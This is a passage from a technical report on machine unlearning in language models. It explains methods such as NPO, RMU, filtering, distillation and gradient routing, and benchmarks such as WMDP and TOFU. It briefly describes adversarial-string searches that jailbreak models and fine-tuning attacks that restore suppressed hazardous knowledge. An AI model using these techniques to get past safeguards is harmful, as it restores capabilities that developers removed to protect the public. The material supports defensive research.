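| r | Factor with β = 1 | Factor with β = 0.5 | Factor with β = 0.1 | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 1 |

NPO and gradient ascent start with the same step, but NPO's step shrinks relative to gradient ascent's as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 1, it is 2 per cent as large once the answer is a hundredth as likely as it was at the start. A smaller β reduces this shrinkage, and as β approaches zero NPO becomes gradient ascent.

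The ratio r compares whole answers, so the factor can slow unlearning early. If each token of a 20-token answer becomes 10 per cent less likely, r is already 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and the factor with β = 1 is 0.22. At that point, the model may still rank every token of the answer first.

Zhang and colleagues proved, for a simple classifier under restrictive assumptions, that the distance the weights move from their starting point grows linearly with the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. Their experiments on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model were consistent with this result. When the task was to forget a tenth of the invented authors, only NPO with a retain loss statistically matched a reference model while keeping most of the model's general ability. The resulting model answered questions about the forgotten authors in fluent sentences with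 the wrong details.

Giving the retain loss more weight also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the retain loss preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the specifics. If so, the two terms together lead the model to produce a well-formed guess, as a reference model would.

But NPO doesn't set a target for how much the model should forget. A model that was never trained on text about the Eiffel Tower might still answer "Paris" one time in ten, but the NPO loss keeps falling until the probability of "Paris" reaches zero. Training slows near the right point only if the developer chooses β, the retain loss and the number of steps well. These methods are still the usual baselines. *Replay What Matters* (2026) proposes a reinforcement-learning approach and lists gradient difference, the KL penalty, refusal training, DPO and NPO as its baselines.

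### Scrambling the internal representation

All the forget losses so far act on the probabilities that come out of the model. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, designed for hazardous knowledge, acts instead on the activations at a fairly early layer. Before training, RMU draws a vector u of random numbers between 0 and 1, scales it to length 1 and then keeps it fixed. It also picks a layer ℓ and a number c. The forget loss is

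forget loss = average over tokens of ‖h_new − c·u‖²

where h_new is the vector that the model being trained has at layer ℓ for a token of hazardous text. The retain loss compares the same model with a frozen copy of the original on ordinary text:

retain loss = average over tokens of ‖h_new − h_old‖²

RMU adds the two losses after multiplying the retain loss by α. For Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, α was 1,200, so moving an ordinary token's activation by a distance of only 0.1 added 12 to the loss.

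As a small example of the effect on hazardous text, suppose u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). Two hazardous words start with the activations (1, 2) and (3, −1), which point in very different directions. After training, they might be at (5.9, 8.1) and (6.1, 7.9). The later layers rescale their input to a standard length before using it. If that length is 1, the vectors become (0.59, 0.81) and (0.61, 0.79), which are so similar that the later layers can hardly distinguish the two words. For ordinary text, the later layers receive almost the same input as before training.

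The direction of u matters little. An earlier version of the method pushed activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge, but Li and colleagues found that it worked because it made the activations larger. They therefore replaced the novice direction with a random one. They attribute the method's success to later layers having difficulty processing the enlarged vectors.

The forget set was research papers for biology and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub for cybersecurity. The retain set was general text from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless biology and computing texts to use as retain sets, but RMU worked better when the retain set was quite unlike the forget set, since similar text could teach the model the unwanted material again.

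RMU changes very few weights. It trains only the MLPs in layer ℓ and the two layers before it, which in Zephyr-7B are layers 5, 6 and 7 of 32, and leaves every later layer unchanged. The work on factual recall described earlier found that many layers contribute to a fact, so much of what the model relied on to answer a hazardous question is probably still there but receives an input it cannot use. In this report's terms, that is suppression. Li and colleagues write that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

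They also report evidence that the suppression is strong. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the right answer from a model's activations, did only slightly better than chance at every layer. The knowledge could still be intact in the weights, however. If the later layers never receive a usable representation of the question, they never compute the answer, so a probe can't find it in the activations.

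Li and colleagues also used a program that searches for a string of characters to make a model comply with a harmful request. In a test on just two prompts, the original Yi-34B, a larger open model, complied in under 50 steps, while the treated version still produced only gibberish after 2,500. In a model treated with an early version of the method, further training on the cybersecurity forget set restored the lost test scores. Li and colleagues consider this outside the method's purpose, which is to protect models whose weights stay with the developer.

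A later analysis, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, reached a similar view by studying the activations directly. It argues that RMU works mostly by flooding the residual stream with "junk", and that removing the junk recovers a significant part of the knowledge, but not all.

### The WMDP benchmark

Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark to measure hazardous knowledge without publishing any. It contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Experts wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to, borders on or forms part of what an attacker would need. The team removed anything that reviewers considered sensitive.

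RMU targeted only biology and cybersecurity, because Li and colleagues doubted that unlearning chemistry would be worth the cost to the model's general abilities. These were the results in 2024, in per cent correct before and after RMU, on open models that are weak by today's standards:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
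| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

None of the three older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B brought its score close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with random answers and a KL penalty, lowered the biology score only to 59.5, while the MMLU score fell to 44.7. The model's conversation score also fell, from 7.33 to 1.00.

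The overall MMLU score fell only slightly, but scores in subjects close to the removed knowledge fell much more. Zephyr-7B's score on the virology part of MMLU fell from 52.4 to 25.9 per cent, which is no better than guessing, and its score on computer security fell from 65 to 45. Its college biology score fell by only about five points. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), which proposes a successor to RMU, attributes the damage to "unstructured, feature-agnostic perturbations" that do not separate harmful from useful knowledge where the two overlap.

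### What multiple choice cannot measure

WMDP takes the letter that a model scores highest, out of A, B, C and D, as its answer. A model with no knowledge of the subject gets about 25 per cent, as does one that retains the knowledge but can no longer interpret the question, which is roughly the state that RMU is designed to produce. The benchmark therefore cannot distinguish suppression from removal. Because only the top choice counts, a model that always ranked the right answer second would score zero.

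A score slightly above chance is also hard to interpret. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4. By that formula, Zephyr-7B knew about 52 per cent of the biology answers before RMU and 8 per cent afterwards. With 1,273 questions, its score of 31.2 per cent after RMU is too far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing to be luck. But a model that had never seen a hazardous text might also beat chance, because general biology is enough to rule out some wrong options. Without such a model for comparison, we can't tell whether the remaining 8 per cent is a failure of unlearning.

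Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. The claim about high scores holds up well, but the claim about low scores is more convincing for an untreated model than for one trained to fail at the subject, because that training may affect exam questions more than other uses. Four-option multiple-choice questions do not test whether a model can write out a procedure, find the fault in a failed experiment or pursue a goal over many steps, as AI agents now do.

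The team made one check on how far the result extends, testing Zephyr-7B on 122 biology questions withheld as too sensitive to publish. The model's scores on them were similar to its WMDP scores both before and after RMU, which supports using the published questions as a stand-in for more dangerous ones. However, the withheld questions came from the same writing process, and the biology forget set included papers that the team had used to write WMDP questions.

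### Matching the objective to the content

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, argue that the right forget loss depends on what the model should lose. Researchers have mostly treated unlearning as one problem with competing solutions. The paper compares hazardous knowledge with toxic language, which is more a habit of expression than a body of facts. An RMU-type loss reduced toxicity by only 2 to 3 per cent.

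To find out why, they trained a probe at several layers to recognise toxic text. Each probe gives a direction in the residual stream that separates toxic text from the rest, and the directions at different layers often had little in common. They therefore acted on many layers at once:

forget loss = sum over chosen layers of (h · d)²

Here h is the activation at the last token of a toxic text and d is that layer's toxicity direction. The loss is zero when h has no component along d. Applying this loss to nine layers reduced toxicity by 6 to 24 per cent in four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The comparison changes both the number of layers and the direction of the push. But the number of layers seems to matter, because when the team varied it in one model, changing only one or two layers left toxicity almost the same.

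For hazardous knowledge, they kept RMU's design but compared only the directions of the activations, ignoring their lengths, and adjusted α automatically during training. To give each model a single score, they corrected its WMDP and MMLU scores for guessing, then multiplied the share of WMDP answers it does not know by the share of MMLU answers it does know. In the 2024 biology result, Zephyr-7B's score rose from 0.21 to 0.39.

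The new method beat RMU on three of the four models, by 0.43 to 0.40 on Mistral-7B, 0.33 to 0.30 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.35 to 0.28 on Olmo3-7B. On Llama3.1-8B the new method scored 0.00, which under the formula must mean that the model's general knowledge had fallen to about the level of guessing. RMU did no better than the untreated model on Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Li and colleagues had tuned RMU separately for each model, with c at 6.5 for one and 300 for the others, so poor tuning may partly explain these results. Even so, RMU's 2024 scores are a poor guide to how it will perform on a different model.

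The ranking of methods also changes with the content. In *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026), Li, Tao and colleagues compared several methods on invented authors, whom the model had met only in a recent round of fine-tuning, and on real people, whom it knew from its original training. These are Llama-3.2-3B's scores on the questions it was supposed to keep answering:

| Method | Invented authors | Real people |
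|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Gradient difference | 89.4 | 81.0 |
| RMU | 93.7 | 77.8 |
| NPO | 87.3 | 56.3 |

RMU did the least damage to knowledge of the invented authors, gradient difference did the least to knowledge of real people, and NPO lost about a third of what it should have kept. One column measures word overlap and the other multiple-choice answers, so only the order within each column is comparable. On a second model, RMU did less damage than gradient difference for real people as well, and NPO again did much worse than both.

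In the test on real people, all three methods also reduced accuracy on the forget set to exactly zero. A model that had never heard of these people would get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. A model that gets none right either still recognises the correct option and avoids it, or no longer answers in the required form.

### Telling damage from intended change

Every retain loss compares the treated model with a reference, usually the original model. Li, Tao and colleagues, who study defences against relearning, point out that this causes a problem when a company expects to keep training its model after unlearning. These defences simulate later fine-tuning during unlearning so that the forgotten material stays suppressed. If the retain loss compares the fine-tuned model with the one before fine-tuning, it penalises everything the fine-tuning taught, including what the company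 wanted the model to learn.

Suppose a news agency fine-tunes the model to sort articles by topic, and this raises the probability of "sport" after a certain retained text from 20 to 60 per cent. Comparing the model with its earlier version would count the whole rise as damage. Li, Tao and colleagues instead compare it with a copy that lacks the defence but receives the same weight change. If the copy also gives "sport" 60 per cent, the fine-tuning caused the rise and the penalty is zero. If the defended model gives only 45 per cent while the copy gives 60, the penalty applies to the 15-point difference, which the defence caused.

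They tested both comparisons on Llama-3.2-3B after gradient difference, then fine-tuned the resulting models to classify news. Accuracy was 78.9 per cent with the usual comparison, 85.2 per cent with the matched comparison and 82.0 per cent with no defence. The two defended models scored almost the same on retained questions, at 93.1 and 92.9. The standard check for damage, which measures whether a model still gives its old answers, therefore did not show that the usual comparison had made the model worse at learning new ones.

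Reducing the usual penalty to a tenth of its normal weight raised accuracy on the news task only to 81.4 per cent and almost eliminated the defence against relearning. The matched comparison did better on the news task at all four weights tested, but the experiments used models with only 3 to 4 billion parameters.

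## Removing knowledge: what it would mean for it to be gone

A model can score low on WMDP whether the knowledge has been suppressed or removed. Removal leaves the model no better able to give or regain the knowledge than one that never learned it. Researchers have tried to define this precisely by requiring the treated model to be equivalent to one retrained without the data, by requiring it to be statistically close to such a model, and by measuring how hard it is to bring the knowledge back. In some cases, a model can meet one definition but not another.

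### Retraining without the data

The most literal way to remove a document is to delete it from the training data and train again. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, made this the standard for exact unlearning. If D is the training data without the document d, unlearning is exact when

distribution of models (train on D and d, then unlearn d) = distribution of models (train on D)

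The definition compares distributions because training is partly random. The starting weights and the order of the examples vary, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. The unlearning procedure must therefore be as likely as retraining to produce any given model, but its output doesn't have to match any particular retrained model.

Full retraining meets the definition but requires repeating the whole training computation. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced that computation with sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated (SISA) training. The developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' outputs by vote. Each document influences only one model, so deleting it requires retraining only that model. Within a shard, the developer adds the data slice by slice and saves the weights before each new slice. Retraining can then resume from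 the last save before the deleted document was added.

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled 8 deletion requests on a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining. For 18 requests on images of house numbers, it was 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a harder image dataset, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, although starting from an already trained model made the drop much smaller. The speed-up shrinks with more requests because they fall in different shards. Eight requests spread at random over 20 shards affect about 7 of them, and 39 requests affect about 17.

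These models were classifiers, which only have to choose a label. The scheme is much less attractive for a language model, since each of the 20 models would learn from only a twentieth of the text and the developer would have to run them all. It also helps only if the unwanted material is in a few shards, as one person's emails might be. Text about viruses would be in every shard.

A deeper limitation of exact unlearning is that it removes the influence of particular documents, but doesn't guarantee that the knowledge in them is gone. Suppose a developer deletes every document that says the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, then retrains the model. Other documents still say that the tower stands on the Champ de Mars, and others that the Champ de Mars is a park in Paris. The new model may well infer from these that the tower is in Paris, even though the unlearning was exact.

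*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on a larger scale, from small language models trained on Wikipedia. Leaving out the articles labelled as biology made a model worse at predicting biology text. Leaving out medicine, chemistry and the environment as well made it worse still, so models had evidently been learning some biology from those articles. The experiment measured how well the models predicted text in general and did not test whether they could work out a particular fact.

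A publisher that wants its novel removed from a model can accept that the model still knows about the novel from reviews and summaries, because the publisher has no claim to what other people wrote. A developer worried about biological weapons needs the knowledge itself removed, because an attacker can use it whichever document the model learned it from. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, distinguish these two meanings of "unlearning". In work on privacy, the forget set and the retain set together make up the training data, and the aim is a model trained only on the retain set. In work on dangerous capabilities, the two sets are only samples of what to remove and what to keep, and the ideal is a model trained without any content directly related to the capability, which is much harder to specify.

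### Close enough to retraining

If exact equivalence takes too much computation, a developer might settle for weights close to those of a retrained model. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) use a simple linear model to show why this fails. The model has one weight for each training example, and a weight is zero unless its example was in the data. If approximate removal leaves a weight at 0.001 instead of zero, the model is almost identical to the retrained one, but anyone who looks at that weight can tell the example was in the data.

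Guo and colleagues therefore define certified removal in terms of what someone could infer from the model. Their definition borrows from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation can reveal about one person's data. For every possible set of models T, it requires

e^(−ε) ≤ P(treated model is in T) / P(retrained model is in T) ≤ e^ε

T can represent any test an investigator might run, such as "the weight for this example is not zero". In the linear example, a retrained model never falls in that set while the treated one does, so the ratio is infinite and no value of ε is large enough. If ε is 0.1, the ratio must lie between 0.905 and 1.105, so an investigator who starts by thinking a model is equally likely to be treated or retrained can never become more than 52.5 per cent sure of either.

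A looser version adds a small allowance δ:

P(treated model is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in T) + δ

The same must hold with the two models swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, a test that flags 10 per cent of retrained models may flag at most about 12 per cent of treated ones.

For linear models, Guo and colleagues proved that a cheap procedure can meet this standard. It makes a single correction to the weights,

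w_new = w + H⁻¹Δ

where Δ is the slope of the removed example's loss at the current weights, and H describes how sharply the loss on the remaining examples curves. Suppose a model has one weight, and its loss is the sum of the squared distances between that weight and the numbers 1, 2 and 6. The best weight is their mean, 3. To remove the 6, Δ is 2 × (3 − 6) = −6 and H is 2 + 2 = 4, so the new weight is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. That is exactly the mean of 1 and 2.

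The correction is exact only for squared losses. For others it leaves a small error that could still reveal the removed example, so the developer has to mask it by adding a random term to the loss during the original training. The bound on this error grows in proportion to the number of removals. The proof also requires the loss to have a single minimum, and a large neural network's loss has many, so it offers no certificate for unlearning in a language model. Even where a certificate is available, it compares the treated model with one retrained on all the other documents, so whatever those documents imply about the Eiffel Tower survives certified removal too.

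### What the final weights can prove

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that someone who asked for a deletion cannot check it by inspecting the finished model, because the same weights can come from different data.

Training proceeds in small batches, and each step moves the weights by the average gradient of the examples in the batch. Different batches can have the same average. In a model with one weight, two examples with gradients of 2 and 4 average 3, and so do two with gradients of 1 and 5. A dishonest developer who has to delete an example can search the rest of the data for a batch with nearly the same average as the one that contained it, and write that batch into the training log instead. After doing this for every step that used the example, the developer has a plausible record of reaching the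 same weights without it, even though the model hasn't changed.

Thudi and colleagues compare this to a castle built of Lego bricks borrowed from friends. When one friend wants a brick back, the builder can hand over an identical brick from another friend and leave the castle intact. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a procedure, and that a developer can prove only that it ran a particular procedure correctly.

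Researchers still dispute how easy such forgery is in practice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) reports that a verifier can easily detect current forgeries because the substitute gradients are not similar enough to the originals. It accepts that infinitely many batches may share a gradient if examples can contain any real numbers, but a forger needs examples that could pass as real data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) takes the approach that Thudi and colleagues recommend. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer show that a computation ran correctly without revealing the data, and adds defences against two known methods of forgery.

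A regulator who wants proof of deletion has reason to follow that debate. But for hazardous knowledge, a clean record of the training data is no substitute for testing what the model can do, because the honest log and the forged log end with the same weights, and so the model has the same abilities either way.

### Two hundred invented authors

A behavioural test needs a reference model for comparison, and developers of large language models rarely have one. The *TOFU* benchmark avoids this problem by testing the removal of knowledge that its researchers added themselves. They had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictional authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and a smaller model, Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to make each model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The reference model is the same base model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors,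 which takes little compute to train. The benchmark is limited because the models learned about the authors only in a short final round of training, whereas a model picks up hazardous knowledge throughout its original training.

For each question about a forgotten author, the benchmark computes a truth ratio:

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of the right answer

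Each probability is first adjusted for the length of the answer. The right answer is paraphrased because fine-tuning makes the original wording unusually probable. For example, one question asks what genre Carmen Montenegro writes in. The right answer is historical fiction, and one wrong answer is romance. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.2 on average, the ratio of wrong to right is 0.25. A reference model that was not trained on facts about her might give 0.5 and 0.45, for a ratio of 0.9.

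The benchmark then compares the unlearned model's ratios with the reference model's, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each threshold, the test computes the share of each model's ratios that falls below it. The test statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares at any threshold. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution, and *TOFU* calls this p-value forget quality. A high value means that the test did not detect a difference between the models. The NPO researchers used this test when they reported a statistical match with a reference model, and *TULIP* (2026), which proposes a newer unlearning method, still uses it.

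In the original experiments, no method reached the usual threshold of 0.05 when the task was to forget two authors, even after ten passes through the data. Some methods reached it when there were more authors to forget, but the models had become unusable.

### Why a high p-value is weak evidence

A high p-value may only mean that the test was too small. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives the approximation

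p ≈ 2 × exp(−n × D²)

where n is the number of questions about the forgotten authors. Suppose the largest gap between the two models is 0.15 in every version of the task:

| Authors to forget | Questions | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.0002 |

The same difference passes easily with two authors and fails with ten.

The truth ratio also discards the size of the probabilities it compares. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.45 give a ratio of 0.9, but so do 0.005 and 0.0045, so a model that hardly ever produces a sensible answer can match the reference model. And because the test pools the ratios from all the questions, it ignores which ratio belongs to which question. A model could therefore do well on entirely different questions from the reference model without affecting the result.

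Measured forgetting can also depend on the choice of wording. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make Llama-3.1-8B forget two of the authors. Forget quality, reported as a base-10 logarithm where 0 is perfect, improved from −20.73 to −5.03. Yet the model still recited original answers word for word, including that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The paraphrases had become less probable, but the original sentences had not. A score of −5.03 still clearly fails the test, but the result shows that the score can improve enormously without any forgetting that a user would notice.

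Cho and colleagues propose a measure that does not depend on a fixed set of answers. Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence (FADE) samples 100 answers per question from each model and computes how probable they are under both:

FADE = average of log(p_reference / p_unlearned) over the reference model's answers + average of log(p_unlearned / p_reference) over the unlearned model's answers

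FADE is zero when the two distributions match. Suppose there are only two possible answers about Montenegro, and the reference model gives each 50 per cent. Before unlearning, the model gives "historical fiction" 90 per cent, which makes FADE 0.88. If unlearning pushes that down to 1 per cent, FADE rises to 2.25. The model has gone from favouring the answer to avoiding it, and it is further from the reference than before unlearning. Cho and colleagues tested five methods, including gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO, and found that many unlearned models had moved away from the reference in this way.

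### The same outputs from different weights

Even a perfect FADE score would reflect only a model's current outputs. Lee and colleagues tested whether matching outputs is enough for removal, under conditions more favourable than any developer could expect.

Researchers trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean as the skill to remove. They also trained an oracle, a model of the same design, on the English text alone. They then used distillation to train two students to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students' KL divergence from the oracle fell almost to zero.

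Lee and colleagues next fine-tuned both students and the oracle on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates, and judged each model by the rate that worked best for the attacker. The student with bilingual weights relearned Korean quickly, while the student that started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the oracle. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, where the models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

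Since the outputs matched, the difference must lie in the weights. The first student may have still computed its Korean and cancelled it in the residual stream, a cancellation that further training could quickly undo. The experiment does not establish this, but it shows that two models can agree almost perfectly on the tested text and still differ greatly in how easily they regain a skill.

Lee and colleagues conclude that training on outputs is probably not enough for robust unlearning, even with an ideal target to copy, but that distilling a model into a fresh network passes on its behaviour without its hidden abilities. To test distillation without such a target, they treated models with gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it reads text from the forget set. Students distilled from these models into random weights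 relearned much more slowly than the treated models, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. RMU did less well in arithmetic because its student had a worse teacher. The RMU-treated model kept only 62 per cent accuracy on addition and subtraction, against 80 per cent with MaxEnt.

Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, mixes the weights of the treated model with random noise N before distillation:

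damaged weights = (1 − α) × treated weights + α × β × N

The number β sets the strength of the noise. With α at 0 the weights stay as they are, and as α approaches 1 almost nothing of them remains. More damage made relearning slower but took more computing to repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80 per cent of the computing. It needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data, which may be the larger advantage. Still, much of the appeal of unlearning was that it would take far less computing than retraining, and UNDO takes well over half as much.

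These results come mainly from very small models in which the unwanted skill made up half the training text, far more than hazardous material would in practice. In a test on Google's existing Gemma-2-2B model, UNDO made WMDP knowledge harder to relearn, but MMLU scores were 4.88 per cent lower on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect the cause was too little distillation, since they used text amounting to 0.015 per cent of the model's original training data. The failure of one student model also does not prove that every change to a trained model's weights must leave the skill easy to recover.

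### The cost of getting it back

The experiment suggests defining knowledge as removed if an attacker needs at least as much data and computing to restore it as to teach it to a model that never had it. This definition distinguishes between the two students, which comparing their outputs could not do.

A badly damaged model is a hard case for this definition. A network with random weights contains no knowledge of virology and would take a very long time to learn any, but nobody would call that successful unlearning. The comparison is fair only between models with similar general ability. Shilov and colleagues faced a mild form of this problem because their method left a model slightly worse at general text than filtering did. They therefore also fine-tuned equally weak checkpoints from earlier in the filtered models' training. Late in fine-tuning, their model's curve converged with that of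 one of these checkpoints, so it was no more robust than filtering would make it.

The definition also makes removal a matter of degree. Removal means that an attacker has to supply the knowledge again, since even a model that has never read any biology can learn it from enough biology text. How much the attacker has to supply depends on the attack, and an experiment that fails to restore the knowledge may have used the wrong data or learning rate. The amount measured in an experiment is therefore an upper limit on what a more skilled attacker would need.

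### Models that never learned it

Filtering the training data comes closest to showing what a model without the knowledge looks like. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with text related to biological threats and some without it.

The researchers used another language model to extract a list of telltale terms from the 24,453 papers in the WMDP biology forget set. Their filter kept any document with fewer than two of these terms, which was more than 90 per cent of the data. The strong version of the filter discarded the rest. A weaker version used a small classifier during the last stage of training to put back documents that mentioned pathogens harmlessly, such as advice to cover a cough. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

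Filtering caused no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. On a version of the WMDP biology questions that does not show the answer options, the filtered models scored at chance. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked them with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related papers, and they remained substantially resistant. Safeguards added after training have typically failed within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles activations much as RMU does. Models with circuit breaking scored slightly lower than filtered models on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but the safeguard became ineffective even after fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores, so a lower score on the multiple-choice questions does not show that knowledge was removed more thoroughly.

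O'Brien and colleagues caution that 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 per cent of what the models first trained on, and that anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They think obtaining suitable text might be the real obstacle, since even the fairly harmless WMDP dataset was expensive to make. Their models were also small, had no training to follow instructions, and were tested only on multiple-choice questions about proxies for dangerous knowledge. A filtered model can still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt.

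Filtering depends on identifying hazardous documents accurately. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A stricter filter removes more hazardous text but also discards more useful science.

### Knowledge in removable parts

Another approach is to let the model learn from everything but control where the knowledge is stored. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced this method, which limits which weights can learn from which data and later deletes the part that learned the unwanted material. In a test on a model with 0.7 billion weights, 20 words related to virology were enough to steer much of the model's knowledge of the subject into a small group of neurons. After the group was deleted and the model was retrained on some virology text, its loss had risen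 by 0.182 on WMDP biology papers, compared with 0.032 on general text.

Shilov and colleagues refined this into selective gradient masking. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. On text labelled as biology, they set the gradients for all other weights to zero, so only the reserved ones could change. On a small sample of text labelled as something else, they switched the reserved parts off, which trained the model to work without them. The remaining text trained the whole network normally. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

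They did this with a model of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7 per cent of the tokens, and then measured how much biology text it took to bring each model back to the level of one that had trained on everything:

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after ordinary training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filter: biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
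| Filter: biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Judging removal by how hard the knowledge is to recover, masking worked about as well as strict filtering, and RMU worked much less well. Masking preserved more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the strict filter did, but it slowed general learning by about 5 or 6 per cent.

The main advantage of reserving weights for a subject and later deleting them is that the method tolerates mistakes in the labels. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in the subject, unlabelled text about it mostly changes those weights too. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a model of 64 million weights that learned English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish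 as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount. If they had filtered out the labelled Spanish instead, the model would still have learned from all 144 million unlabelled tokens. But the models are tiny, and they call the work a proof of concept.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, took the idea to larger models and several subjects at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module to every MLP layer for each restricted subject. The layer's output is

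output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. On a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the batch, while the rest of the network learns from it only some of the time, half the time in the main experiment. On general text, a randomly chosen module is sometimes on as well, so that the core works either way. With modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, one training run gives 16 possible combinations.

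Roland and colleagues score a model by how far through training a baseline that learned from all the data was when it reached the same loss. A score of 1 matches the finished baseline. In a test with children's stories, a filtered model, trained without stories on one topic, scored 0.65 on that topic because the other stories had taught it most of the language. A model that never learned a subject can therefore score well above zero. GRAM scored 0.61 with its module for that topic turned off. When the researchers hid half the labels in a more realistic dataset, the filtered model scored 0.85 on the restricted subjects and GRAM scored 0.60.

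They also tested recovery on that dataset, using models with 800 million weights and about half a million tokens from each restricted subject. GRAM resisted recovery about as well as filtering, while a model treated with MaxEnt after ordinary training returned almost to the level of the baseline. Because this attack was around 600 times smaller than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, the result is strong evidence against MaxEnt but much weaker evidence about how GRAM would hold up against a larger attack.

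From 50 million to 5 billion weights, GRAM stayed close to filtering, and models without the virology module fell further behind the baseline as they grew. The two largest sizes had only one run each, and this series did not include the comparison with MaxEnt. In a blog post on the work, Roland and colleagues add that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, but the baseline improves faster.

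Filtering, masking and GRAM all require the developer to decide what to restrict before training starts, so none of them helps with a model that already exists or a danger nobody anticipated. With GRAM, the developer can still choose later which modules to ship, and could delete the virology module before releasing open weights. But Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary and says the company has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so. Nobody has yet tested how well the modules work once a model has been trained to follow instructions. Some dangerous knowledge may also overlap so heavily with ordinary science that it can't be confined to a module or filtered out without including much of that science too.

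## Is unlearning a special case of editing?

Editing and unlearning, the two options left to a developer once a model is trained, have so far looked like different tools, except that refusal training works much like an edit. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and treats unlearning in general as editing with a refusal as the edit target. If this view is right, developers could make a model unlearn with the calculated weight changes that editing methods use, and findings about edits would apply to unlearning too.

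### A refusal as the new answer

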